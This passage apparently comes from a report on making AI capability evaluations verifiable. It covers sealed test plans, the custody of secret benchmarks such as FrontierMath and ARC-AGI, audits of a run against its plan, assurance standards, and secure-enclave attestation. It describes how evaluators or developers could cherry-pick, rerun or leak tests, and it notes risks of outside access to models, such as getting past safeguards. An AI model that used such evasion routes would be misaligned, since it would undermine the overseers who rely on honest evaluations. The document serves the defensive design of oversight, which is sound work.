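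The delay depends on a guess about future hardware. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. For a more exact date, the evaluator can encrypt the plan so that it opens with a key that a group of servers will publish at a set time. This again requires some trust in the holders, because enough of the servers could together open the plan early.

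Nobody can cancel either kind of lock once copies of the encrypted plan circulate. If the evaluator locks the 300 items for two years and then realises that one of them describes an unpublished step towards a pathogen, every copy can still be decrypted on schedule. A time lock therefore suits the threshold, the exclusion rules and the run limit. Questions that may stay hazardous should be left with people who can postpone their release, even though they could abuse that power.

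### Who could see three secret tests

Three well-known secret tests have long had custodians, but the organisation that runs each test also keeps it, so none has a separate keeper, as it would with an escrow agent.

MLCommons, an industry association with academics and companies on its board, keeps the official prompts for AILuminate, which measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how three suppliers each wrote roughly a third of the prompts, all of which MLCommons owns. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random: a practice set that developers can request and an official set that it keeps confidential. It also generated reserve prompts to rotate into the official set. Each supplier has therefore seen roughly a third of the official prompts, though it may not know which of its prompts are official. Developers whose models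 MLCommons tested through an interface received official prompts on their own servers. A 2026 enclave pilot with MLCommons prompts tried to avoid this exposure.

MLCommons has an interest in getting companies to adopt its benchmark. Companies that sponsored the work could have their systems included in the first results, and the paper's contributors include employees of Google and Meta, whose models were among the first tested. A relying party therefore has to trust MLCommons to keep its contributors away from its official prompts, although this overlap isn't evidence of a leak.

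ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, divides its secret tasks by who will see them. It sends the semi-private set to the servers of developers who have agreed to retain no data, and it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time. The private set is for a competition, and only a small number of trusted parties can see its tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls that set "theoretically free from leakage". But people outside the organisation have seen ARC-AGI-2 tasks, because 2 to 10 members of the public attempted each one to establish that humans could solve it.

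ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It discloses its donors, gives them no access to the secret tasks, and bars staff and board members from decisions about laboratories in which they have a personal interest. In June 2026 Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified evaluations on those terms in order to keep its tasks secret, so the model did not receive a verified score.

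FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had the worst conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for the test and was also one of the companies taking it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch, a research organisation, could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the material was only verbal.

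Epoch AI has since adopted a fairer rule for a separate collection of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page about those problems, it offers paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits to giving access uniformly, with no exclusive deals.

### Leaks that only show up in the scores

A custodian may never learn that someone has copied a file, so all three organisations check models' scores for signs of a leak. ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, because a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private tasks have become known. When it verifies an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2, it expects the two scores to be within 3 percentage points of each other. MLCommons can watch for overfitting as it rotates in reserve prompts, and it can permanently ban developers who break its rules.

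Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores where OpenAI had the problems or solutions with its scores where Epoch had withheld them. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. The model solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch had withheld. This 10-point gap could easily be chance, because with so few withheld problems the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points. On the hardest tier the gap was reversed, with the model solving 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it lacked. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

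A holdout of 53 problems can therefore reveal only an advantage of roughly 15 points or more. The holdout is even weaker when the developer has the problem statements, because the developer can pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier.

### Release at a convenient time

FrontierMath also shows how an interested party can delay disclosure. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% in its demonstration, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the partnership at that point but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the answers until contributors and others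 had raised concerns.

An evaluator can do the same with a sealed plan, opening it when the result is flattering and citing security to keep it sealed when it isn't. An escrow agreement doesn't prevent this if every release needs the evaluator's consent. The release conditions have to take effect without that consent, and the agent should publish them on the day of the deposit so that outsiders notice when a release is overdue.

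### What the holder of a plan cannot tell

An agent can check the hash to confirm that it has the right file, but a file with a faulty answer key would pass the same check. When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, which together made up 42% of the total. Few outsiders could have found the errors, because Epoch has made only twelve of the problems public. Someone who understands the subject should therefore review the plan before the evaluator seals it.

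The agent also doesn't know what happened during the run. OpenAI produced o3's first FrontierMath score itself. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Epoch's own results later differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed more computing during the test, or run a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). Epoch had the problems and the answers but could only guess at the cause, because it had not been involved in OpenAI's runs. An escrow agent that has kept the plan intact is in the same position unless someone, usually an auditor, can compare the plan with the records of the run.

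## Having an auditor certify that the plan was followed

An auditor compares the sealed plan with the records of the run and tells the relying party whether they match. Suppose the evaluator reports 112 correct answers in the 300-item evaluation, where 120 would be a cause for concern. The regulator cannot see the items or the weights, so it relies on an auditor who can examine both.

METR has already done something similar on a small scale by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Because METR had also read an unredacted safety document, it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the review among the first audits at the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led that paper and also took part in a double-blind test of a Gemini model.

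### Comparing the run with the plan

The auditor opens the plan, recomputes the root from the parts and their salts, and compares it with the published root. If the two roots match, it doesn't matter whether the copy of the plan came from the evaluator or an escrow agent. The auditor also confirms from an independent timestamp that the commitment was made before the run, and checks the run register for other plans and attempts.

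Next, the evaluator gives the auditor the 300 prompts, answers and grades in order, along with the scoring program, whose hash must match the one in the plan. The developer gives the auditor its server's record of the requests. Both records should show about 300 requests and 600,000 tokens. If the server received 900 requests from the evaluator's account, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 600.

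The auditor then hashes the weights on the developer's machine and compares the result with the model hash in the plan. Only the hash has to leave the machine. A match shows that the developer has the right file, but a different file could have produced the answers. To check whether the right file produced them, the auditor loads its weights and repeats part of the run with the planned prompts, settings and seed.

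Rescoring all 300 stored answers takes almost no effort. Rerunning the model on every item would also be practical here, but not if each item were an agent task lasting several hours. AVERI's second level therefore has auditors reproduce a sample of a company's evaluations.

The auditor can choose the sample to catch the errors that would change the verdict. The reported score is 8 below the danger mark, so a model that should have triggered the alarm must have at least 8 correct answers recorded as failures. All of these would be among the 188 recorded failures. If the auditor re-runs 60 of those 188 at random, the chance of missing all 8 is

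(128/188) × (127/187) × … × (121/181) ≈ 4.3%.

If the auditor drew the 60 from all 300 items instead, the chance would be about 16%.

Rounding differences between processors can change answers, so a changed answer doesn't prove cheating. If one of the 60 sampled failures becomes a success, the best estimate is that about three of all 188 failures would, raising the score to 115, not counting any successes that became failures. If ten of the 60 change, the auditor should stop sampling and re-run everything.

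The auditor then drafts a list of every departure from the plan. AVERI's paper recommends giving the audited company a chance to correct factual errors and keeping a record of its replies. Here, both the developer and the evaluator need that chance, but the auditor has to remove the test items from the developer's copy and confidential details about the model from the evaluator's.

### Deciding which deviations matter

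In accountancy, an error is material if it could reasonably change a decision that somebody bases on the report. For a sealed plan with a threshold, the auditor can often test this by calculating the worst case. An audit of the 300-item run might turn up these deviations:

| Deviation | Worst case for the score of 112 | Auditor's response |
|---|---|---|
| The server cut answers off at 3,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and 11 of those answers counted as wrong | 123, if all 11 would have been correct | Re-run the 11 at the correct limit |
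| The evaluator restarted the run after the program had read 25 items, which the plan forbids | 113, because the model solved 9 of the 25 the first time and 8 the second | Report both scores |
| The evaluator used a newer version of the scoring program | 112, because the committed version gives the same grades | Report it |
| The server record contains a complete run that is missing from the register | Impossible to calculate | Refuse a favourable opinion until someone explains it |

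The token limit is material at first, because the worst-case score of 123 is above the mark. If the auditor re-runs the 11 answers and the model solves two, the score becomes 114. The restart adds at most one point, for a total of 115, so these two deviations don't change the verdict. If the server had cut off only five answers, the worst case would have been 117, and the auditor would not have needed to re-run them.

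The unregistered run matters whatever its score was, because the regulator no longer knows whether the evaluator chose between two results.

The auditor should write down the rule for materiality before seeing the score. Otherwise the auditor could change the rule to suit the result, a freedom the sealed plan took away from the evaluator. AVERI's paper recommends predefined criteria, but it also recommends letting auditors widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. An auditor can do both by reporting the added checks separately from the planned ones.

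### What the auditor can sign

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accountants use for many kinds of checks, including some unrelated to money. Two of these standards offer three kinds of report that would suit a sealed plan.

The most modest is a report on agreed-upon procedures. Under IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)*, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings. According to Forvis Mazars' *The new agreed upon procedure standard* (2022), the findings should be objectively verifiable and exclude opinions, conclusions and recommendations. A report on the 300-item run might read:

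> We recomputed the root of the sealed plan, and it matched the published value. We scored all 300 stored answers with the committed program and counted 112 correct. We re-ran 60 recorded failures, and 59 failed again.

A reader can infer that the auditor made these checks and got these results, but has to decide whether the checks were sufficient and whether the one changed answer matters. This kind of report suits the fixed computations in an evaluation, since anyone with the files can repeat them. But the auditor can't use it to certify that the evaluator followed the plan, because that is a conclusion, which this kind of report leaves to the reader.

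For a conclusion, the auditor can use ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It has two levels. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states the conclusion in the negative:

> Based on the procedures we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the run departed from the sealed plan in any material respect.

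The auditor may have relied mainly on interviews and a comparison of records, so a deviation could have escaped notice. A reader may still infer that the auditor looked for problems and found none that mattered. The report has to summarise the work, so the reader can check there whether the auditor re-ran anything.

With reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make an undetected material deviation unlikely and states the conclusion positively:

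> In our opinion, the run followed the sealed plan in all material respects, and the score under that plan was below the danger mark.

Most regulators would want this statement, but it isn't a guarantee, and forged records can deceive the auditor. AVERI's paper notes that the public has long expected financial audits to rule out fraud, while auditors claim much less.

An auditor who can't get some of the evidence has to say so in the conclusion. If the developer withheld its server records, the auditor could write that the run followed the plan "except for the possible effects of requests that we could not check". If the missing evidence could undermine the entire result, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion.

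The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* use similar words for something broader. They concern the safety claims of a company, and the evidence grows with each level:

| Level | Usual length | Relevant to a sealed plan | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside tests through an interface | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
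| 2, moderate | Months | Re-running a sample of tests and comparing the tested model with the deployed one | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

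At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. The paper acknowledges that some standards in other fields would not count this as an audit. A level 2 audit can detect someone picking out favourable test results, which a sealed plan is mainly meant to prevent. The paper predicted that level 2 would be ready by mid-2026 and said that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

A certificate for one sealed plan makes a much narrower claim than a company audit, so it should need less evidence for the same confidence. An auditor could reasonably give a positive opinion on the 300-item run without knowing about the developer's other models. The certificate should still name the standard used, because "limited assurance" involves different work under ISAE 3000 than at AVERI's level 1.

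An audit firm may know nothing about pathogens and need an outside biologist to judge a deviation from the plan. Forvis Mazars explains that, for agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner must be able to be involved enough in the expert's work to take responsibility for the findings. Amendments from IAASB (2026) on using outside experts cover both standards and take effect in December 2026.

### What the auditor has to see

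The auditor needs secrets from both sides, so a break-in at the auditor's office could expose more than a break-in at the evaluator's. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map the security risks of outside access to closed models. They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all.

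The study describes three levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and white-box access includes the weights and the training data. The study rates how much each level contributes to risks such as model theft. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, and "medium" means it makes an attack considerably easier.

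A sealed-plan audit would need four of the types of access in the study:

| What the auditor uses | Main risks in RUSI's ratings | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, to re-run items | High for getting past safeguards, medium for copying the model through mass querying | Cap the number of queries and close the account automatically |
| Weights, to hash and load them | High for theft and accidental exposure | Keep them on a machine that blocks exports, and log the session |
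| System prompt and other settings | Medium for getting past safeguards and for accidental exposure | Let the auditor read them on site |
| Test items and results | High for accidental exposure | Screen the readers, use monitored devices and destroy copies afterwards |

The ratings for test items and results concern the developer's evaluation data, but the evaluator's sealed items could leak in the same ways. RUSI rates permission to change a model's weights as the riskiest type of access. An auditor of a sealed plan does not usually need that permission, unless the plan calls for extra training to bring out the model's full ability.

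These ratings are expert judgements, described in the study as indicative. Google supported the project and frontier laboratories took part in the workshops, so developers' concerns were well represented. Most of the technical controls protect the developer's property and are the developer's responsibility. An evaluator would want equivalent controls on the machine where the auditor reads the test items.

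Outside access has led to a serious leak before. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A confidentiality agreement would not have undone the leak, which RUSI attributes to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

AVERI's paper suggests dividing the work so that different auditors see different secrets. In the 300-item audit, one person could read the items and answers while another hashed the weights, and the lead auditor could combine their findings. The paper also borrows the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. Members of the team read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. For a sealed plan, that would mean barring anyone who reads the items from helping the developer train or test models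 for some years.

Re-running items also leaks them if the prompts pass through the developer's ordinary servers. AVERI recommends test environments where the developer can't observe the auditor's tests, along with a promise not to keep the prompts or train on them. It also suggests hiding marker text in the test set. If a later model could reproduce the marker, that would show that someone had trained on the test set, though only after the leak had happened.

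### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to overlook dropped items if they work for the evaluator, or a swapped model if they work for the developer. With a fixed fee, the auditor earns no more for a favourable report, but they may still hope for next year's contract or fear that a developer who dislikes the report will refuse access to its next model.

AVERI's paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AVERI's lowest cost estimate for a level 1 audit is $300,000, so an auditor would need more than $2 million in total annual fees to keep that client below 15%. For a $1 million level 2 audit, it would need more than $10 million to keep the client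 below 10%. AVERI concedes that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers.

Auditors are also scarce. The paper estimates that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, with roughly 21 to 50 of them at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many experts have worked for the laboratories and still hold shares in them. Excluding them all could leave too few people who understand the work.

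The paper therefore proposes stricter rules for the lead auditor than for other team members. The lead should own no direct stake in the audited company, and the others should disclose theirs. People who move between laboratories and auditors should wait out a cooling-off period. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. In the 300-item audit, such a person might check the number format of the weights but should not decide whether a deviation is material.

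AVERI's paper also suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, which research on financial audits has linked to better results. It recommends that a non-profit body inspect the auditors, using standards that the government approves. The body would be modelled on the board that oversees auditors of listed US companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and compare the two conclusions. It could also withdraw the licence of an auditor who did careless work.

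The paper lists other sources of money for audits besides the audited company: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and fees from business customers. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But the paper finds little evidence about which arrangement works best and recommends none. Some of its contributors work for evaluators, a testing company or an AI insurance business, so they may benefit from a larger audit market.

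For a single sealed plan, the regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list. The developer and the evaluator could each pay half the fee into a separate account before the run, and the auditor would receive the fee after delivering a complete report, whether or not it was favourable. The auditor might still hope for repeat business, but neither the developer nor the evaluator could offer it.

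### What an audit costs

AVERI's paper estimates prices for its four audit levels, with "very high uncertainty". A level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These prices cover much more than one test, including interviews, safety documents and attempts to break the safeguards.

A sealed-plan audit should be much cheaper. For the 300-item run, a plausible budget is one working day to check the plan and the register, four to compare the logs, four at the developer's site to hash the weights and re-run items, four to judge deviations with a subject expert, and five to write the report and deal with replies. That makes 18 days, or $36,000 at an assumed rate of $2,000 a day. Security clearance, travel and a hostile developer would add to the cost.

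The cost of an audit depends heavily on how clearly the evaluator wrote the plan, because the auditor may spend days arguing about what a vague phrase meant. Much of the checking can be reused, so a second audit with the same scoring program and log format should take less time.

### What laws and pledges require

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, applies the requirement to those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

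The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) states that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have relevant technical expertise. The software vendor Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

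Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the Act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with one section, on the developer's frontier AI framework (its published approach to managing catastrophic risks). The quoted wording supports the narrower reading. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations, so an agreed-upon procedures report alone would probably not satisfy the law.

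These evaluations can include ones that need a sealed plan. In the version of the bill engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly, catastrophic risks include expert-level help with biological weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But the audit concerns the framework, which can describe a company's approach to testing without fixing any test's items or pass mark. A developer could commit in its framework to sealing a plan before each dangerous-capability test, which would give an auditor a specific promise to check.

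AB 1405 became law in California on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists its subject as the registration of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version, with a state enrolment process and minimum standards for AI audits carried out under state laws. A March 2026 version would also have barred conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Such rules could help a regulator choose an auditor, but they don't specify when an evaluator should finalise a test.

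The original 2025 text of another California bill, SB 813, proposed voluntary certification. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits.

Developers have also made promises that are not backed by law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match the pledge. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice an unregistered run, provided they can see the server records and report what they find.

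None of these measures, as described, requires anyone to fix a test plan before the run. AVERI's paper recommends that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before the results are known, but it has no legal force. For now, a regulator or customer who wants a sealed plan has to make it a condition of a contract or an approval.

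## Running the plan inside a secure enclave

In a secure enclave, a program runs the test in encrypted memory and releases only the result. Nobody has to see the test items or the weights, so the two sides don't have to trust the same auditor with both. But both sides need to know which program is running, because one that copied the prompts to the developer's disk would look the same from outside.

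### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance which software an enclave is running. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes it for a public agency that scores grant proposals with a secret model and a secret rubric. For the 300-item evaluation, the steps would be these:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip.
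2. As the enclave starts, the processor measures the software, which means that it hashes each layer and combines the hash with the one before. With three layers, m₁ = H(firmware), m₂ = H(m₁, operating system) and m₃ = H(m₂, evaluation program). A change in any layer changes m₃.
3. The evaluation program creates a new pair of encryption keys inside the enclave and keeps the private one there.
4. The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
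5. The chip signs a report containing m₃, the program's new public key and the nonce.
6. The evaluator checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that m₃ is the value it expected.
7. If all three checks succeed, the evaluator encrypts the plan with the public key from the report and sends it. The developer makes the same checks with its own nonce before it sends the weights.

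Without the signature, anyone could write such a report on an ordinary computer. Without the nonce, the machine's owner could send a report from last week, when the machine was running the right program. Without the comparison in step 6, a genuine enclave could run the wrong program undetected.

The evaluator needs the source code and a reproducible build to know which measurement to expect. A reproducible build turns the same code into exactly the same program file on any computer. The evaluator builds the program, hashes it and compares the hash with the measurement in the report. If part of the code is secret, the two sides need another way to approve it jointly, as in the enclave pilots of 2024 and 2026.

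The firmware version needs a separate check, because a genuine chip with old firmware may have a known flaw. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists the known flaws in each processor family and what the machine's owner must do to regain trusted status. If a graphics processor (GPU) runs the model, the evaluator needs a second report for the GPU. According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's current GPUs release the session keys only after the checks succeed.

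### Checking the commitment before the run

The measurement identifies the program but not the plan, which arrives after the program has started. The simplest remedy is to write the plan's published root into the source code. The measurement then covers the root, and anyone who rebuilds the program can see it. Similarly, in Bicakci's design, when the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of approved hashes for the model, rubric, prompt template and software. It puts the list in a transparency log, so it can't later change its definition of a correct set-up without leaving a trace. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

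Once the parts of the plan and their salts arrive, the program recomputes the root and shuts down if the result differs from the root in its code. If the evaluator had moved the danger mark from 120 to 130 after publishing the root, the run would not start. The program then hashes the weights and compares the result with the model hash in the plan, so the developer can't send a weaker model. Next it verifies the signature on the random beacon's value for noon on 1 March, and uses that value to draw the 300 items from the pool of 2,000 and to set the sampling seed. It then runs the model, grades the answers and applies the threshold.

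The program ends by signing a statement that contains the root, the model hash, the run number and the score. The statement should also include a commitment to the transcripts. The program should encrypt the transcripts for an auditor or an escrow agent rather than delete them, because without them nobody could investigate a dispute about the score.

The program shouldn't rely on the host machine for the date, since the owner can set the clock. The run must have happened after noon on 1 March, because the beacon value did not exist before then, and it must have happened before the statement appeared in the transparency log.

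A new enclave also keeps no record of earlier runs. Somebody who disliked the first score could discard it and start again, and the second statement would look just as good. This is harder to do alone because each new enclave creates a new key pair, so the evaluator has to encrypt the plan again for every run and can count how often it does so. The evaluator and the developer could still agree to repeat the run in secret. To prevent this, the program could require a signed entry from the run register before starting.

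### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype of such a test, built at the University of Cambridge. The protocol has a preparation step, an audit step, and then a step in which users check that they are talking to the audited model. The paper's "auditor", which supplies the test, is the evaluator in a sealed-plan arrangement.

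An optional preparation step makes a smaller copy of a model that is too large for the enclave. The enclave starts, creates its keys and publishes a report that covers the public key. The developer checks the report and sends the encrypted model. Inside the enclave, the program quantizes the model, rounding its weights to fewer bits. It hashes the original and the copy, signs a statement that links the two hashes, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. The developer gets the copy back encrypted.

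For the audit step, a fresh enclave starts and proves its identity in the same way. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted audit code and test data. The program decrypts everything, hashes the model and the test, and runs the audit code in a sandbox, which prevents the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The audit code produces a single aggregate result, such as "37.3% correct". The enclave publishes this result and a signed statement in the transparency log, then shuts down.

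Releasing only one number limits what can leak. Malicious evaluator code could encode information about the weights in the score, but a score between 0 and 300 can carry only about 8 bits, while even an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights has about 32 billion. Full transcripts could leak far more than a score.

In the paper's description of the protocol, the signed statement binds the result to the hashes of the model and the test. In its pseudocode, however, the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the result beside them. If a program followed the pseudocode literally, someone could replace 42% with 37% and the signature would still be valid. Anyone who implements the protocol should therefore have the enclave sign the result too.

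The protocol also doesn't require a public commitment before the run. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the code and the data beforehand, so the regulator knows what the test should be. A customer who isn't allowed to see the test needs the published root to know that the test predates the score.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service. These enclaves have no GPU, so the researchers quantized the weights to 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. XSum asks for summaries of news articles, which a program scores against reference summaries, with 1 as a perfect match. ToxicChat contains real user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers.

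The researchers repeated the tests without an enclave, first with the same number of processor cores and then on the full machine that the enclave had needed. They also ran the model at 16-bit precision on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
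| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of the prototype at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure understates the difference. It compares the GPU with the four-core machine that had no enclave ($2.61 / $0.12 ≈ 21.7). For the enclave itself, the ratio is

$5.80 / $0.12 ≈ 48.

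At these rates, processing the example's 600,000 tokens would take 3.8 days and cost about $35 in the enclave, compared with 50 minutes and $0.72 on the GPU.

Most of the difference comes from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same four cores without one. Its price per token was more than double mainly because AWS reserves part of the machine for the host, so the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large. Even so, $35 is far less than the $36,000 estimated earlier for an auditor's 18 days. Waiting time and model size are more serious limits. An agent task that produces millions of tokens would take weeks at 1.84 tokens a second, and a frontier model would not fit.

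### Whether a test of the copy covers the original

The preparation step proves that the 4-bit copy was made from a particular original model. Schnabl and colleagues argue that a developer can then deploy the full model and treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But rounding the weights can change how a model behaves, and the signed statement covers only the copy's origin.

Their measurements leave the size of the change unclear. On MMLU, the table shows 51.4% for the copy in the enclave and 58.9% for the 16-bit model, a gap of 7.5 points. But the copy scores 57.4% without the answers that the scoring program could not read, and the text also gives 54.6% for the 16-bit model. This suggests that the table counts unreadable answers as wrong for the copy but leaves them out for the 16-bit model. If so, the gap is about 3 points with unreadable answers included and 1.5 without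 them. The two models also had different context sizes, and with 500 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of 3 points.

A separate comparison of three quantized copies found little difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Among readable answers, the 8-bit copy was 57.5% accurate and the 4-bit copy 56.2%. They gave 11 and 12 toxic answers out of 500, respectively. The 2-bit copy produced many more unreadable answers. The comparison didn't include the 16-bit original, the model a regulator would care about.

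A drop of even 3 percentage points would be 9 items out of 300. An original that solved 125 items would trigger the alarm, which is set at 120, but its copy might solve only 116 and pass. A low score from the copy is therefore weak evidence that the original is safe, unless the score is far below 120. A high score is much stronger evidence of danger, since rounding the weights is unlikely to give a model a skill it lacked.

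If the developer sells the 4-bit version, the test applies to it directly. Otherwise, the evaluator could compare the 4-bit copy with the original on practice items and write a lower danger threshold for the copy into the sealed plan. Testing the original would be better still, but it requires an enclave with a GPU.

### What GPU enclaves can run

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured a much smaller slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. TDX is Intel's enclave technology for whole virtual machines. They tested two models on a single H100, an Nvidia GPU released in 2022, with and without enclave protection. At a fixed rate of requests, throughput without protection was 17.7% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% higher for a 30-billion-parameter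 model, so a fixed amount of work takes about that much longer with protection. A test that takes 50 minutes on an unprotected GPU would take about an hour on a protected one.

They advise reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point, because the larger model reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on. They had switched off Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting unapproved software, so their speed measurements come from a set-up that was not fully secured.

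On Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found a performance loss of only 1–3% after careful tuning. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, but their method was sound because they ran each test twice on the same machine and changed only whether the protection was on. With standard software the loss was often 30–40%, so a team that turns on the protection without tuning may lose much more than 1–3%.

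The GPU calculates at almost full speed in either mode. The delays come from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up because the software sends nearly 200 commands for every token. The researchers removed most of this delay by bundling the commands and copying finished tokens in the background.

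The loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and about 3%, in repeated runs, for answers of 2,048. The example's answers are 2,000 tokens long, close to the length with the smaller loss. If the plan calls for extra training to bring out the model's full ability, the loss during that training is larger, about 10–13% on eight GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid ran an enclave with eight GPUs in one machine, connected by encrypted links. Schnabl and colleagues had written in 2025 that GPU enclaves did not yet support more than one GPU. Each of the eight had 183 GB of usable memory, for a total of about 1.46 TB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter, so it would fit, with some room for the working memory that long answers require. At 16 bits it needs 2 TB and would not fit.

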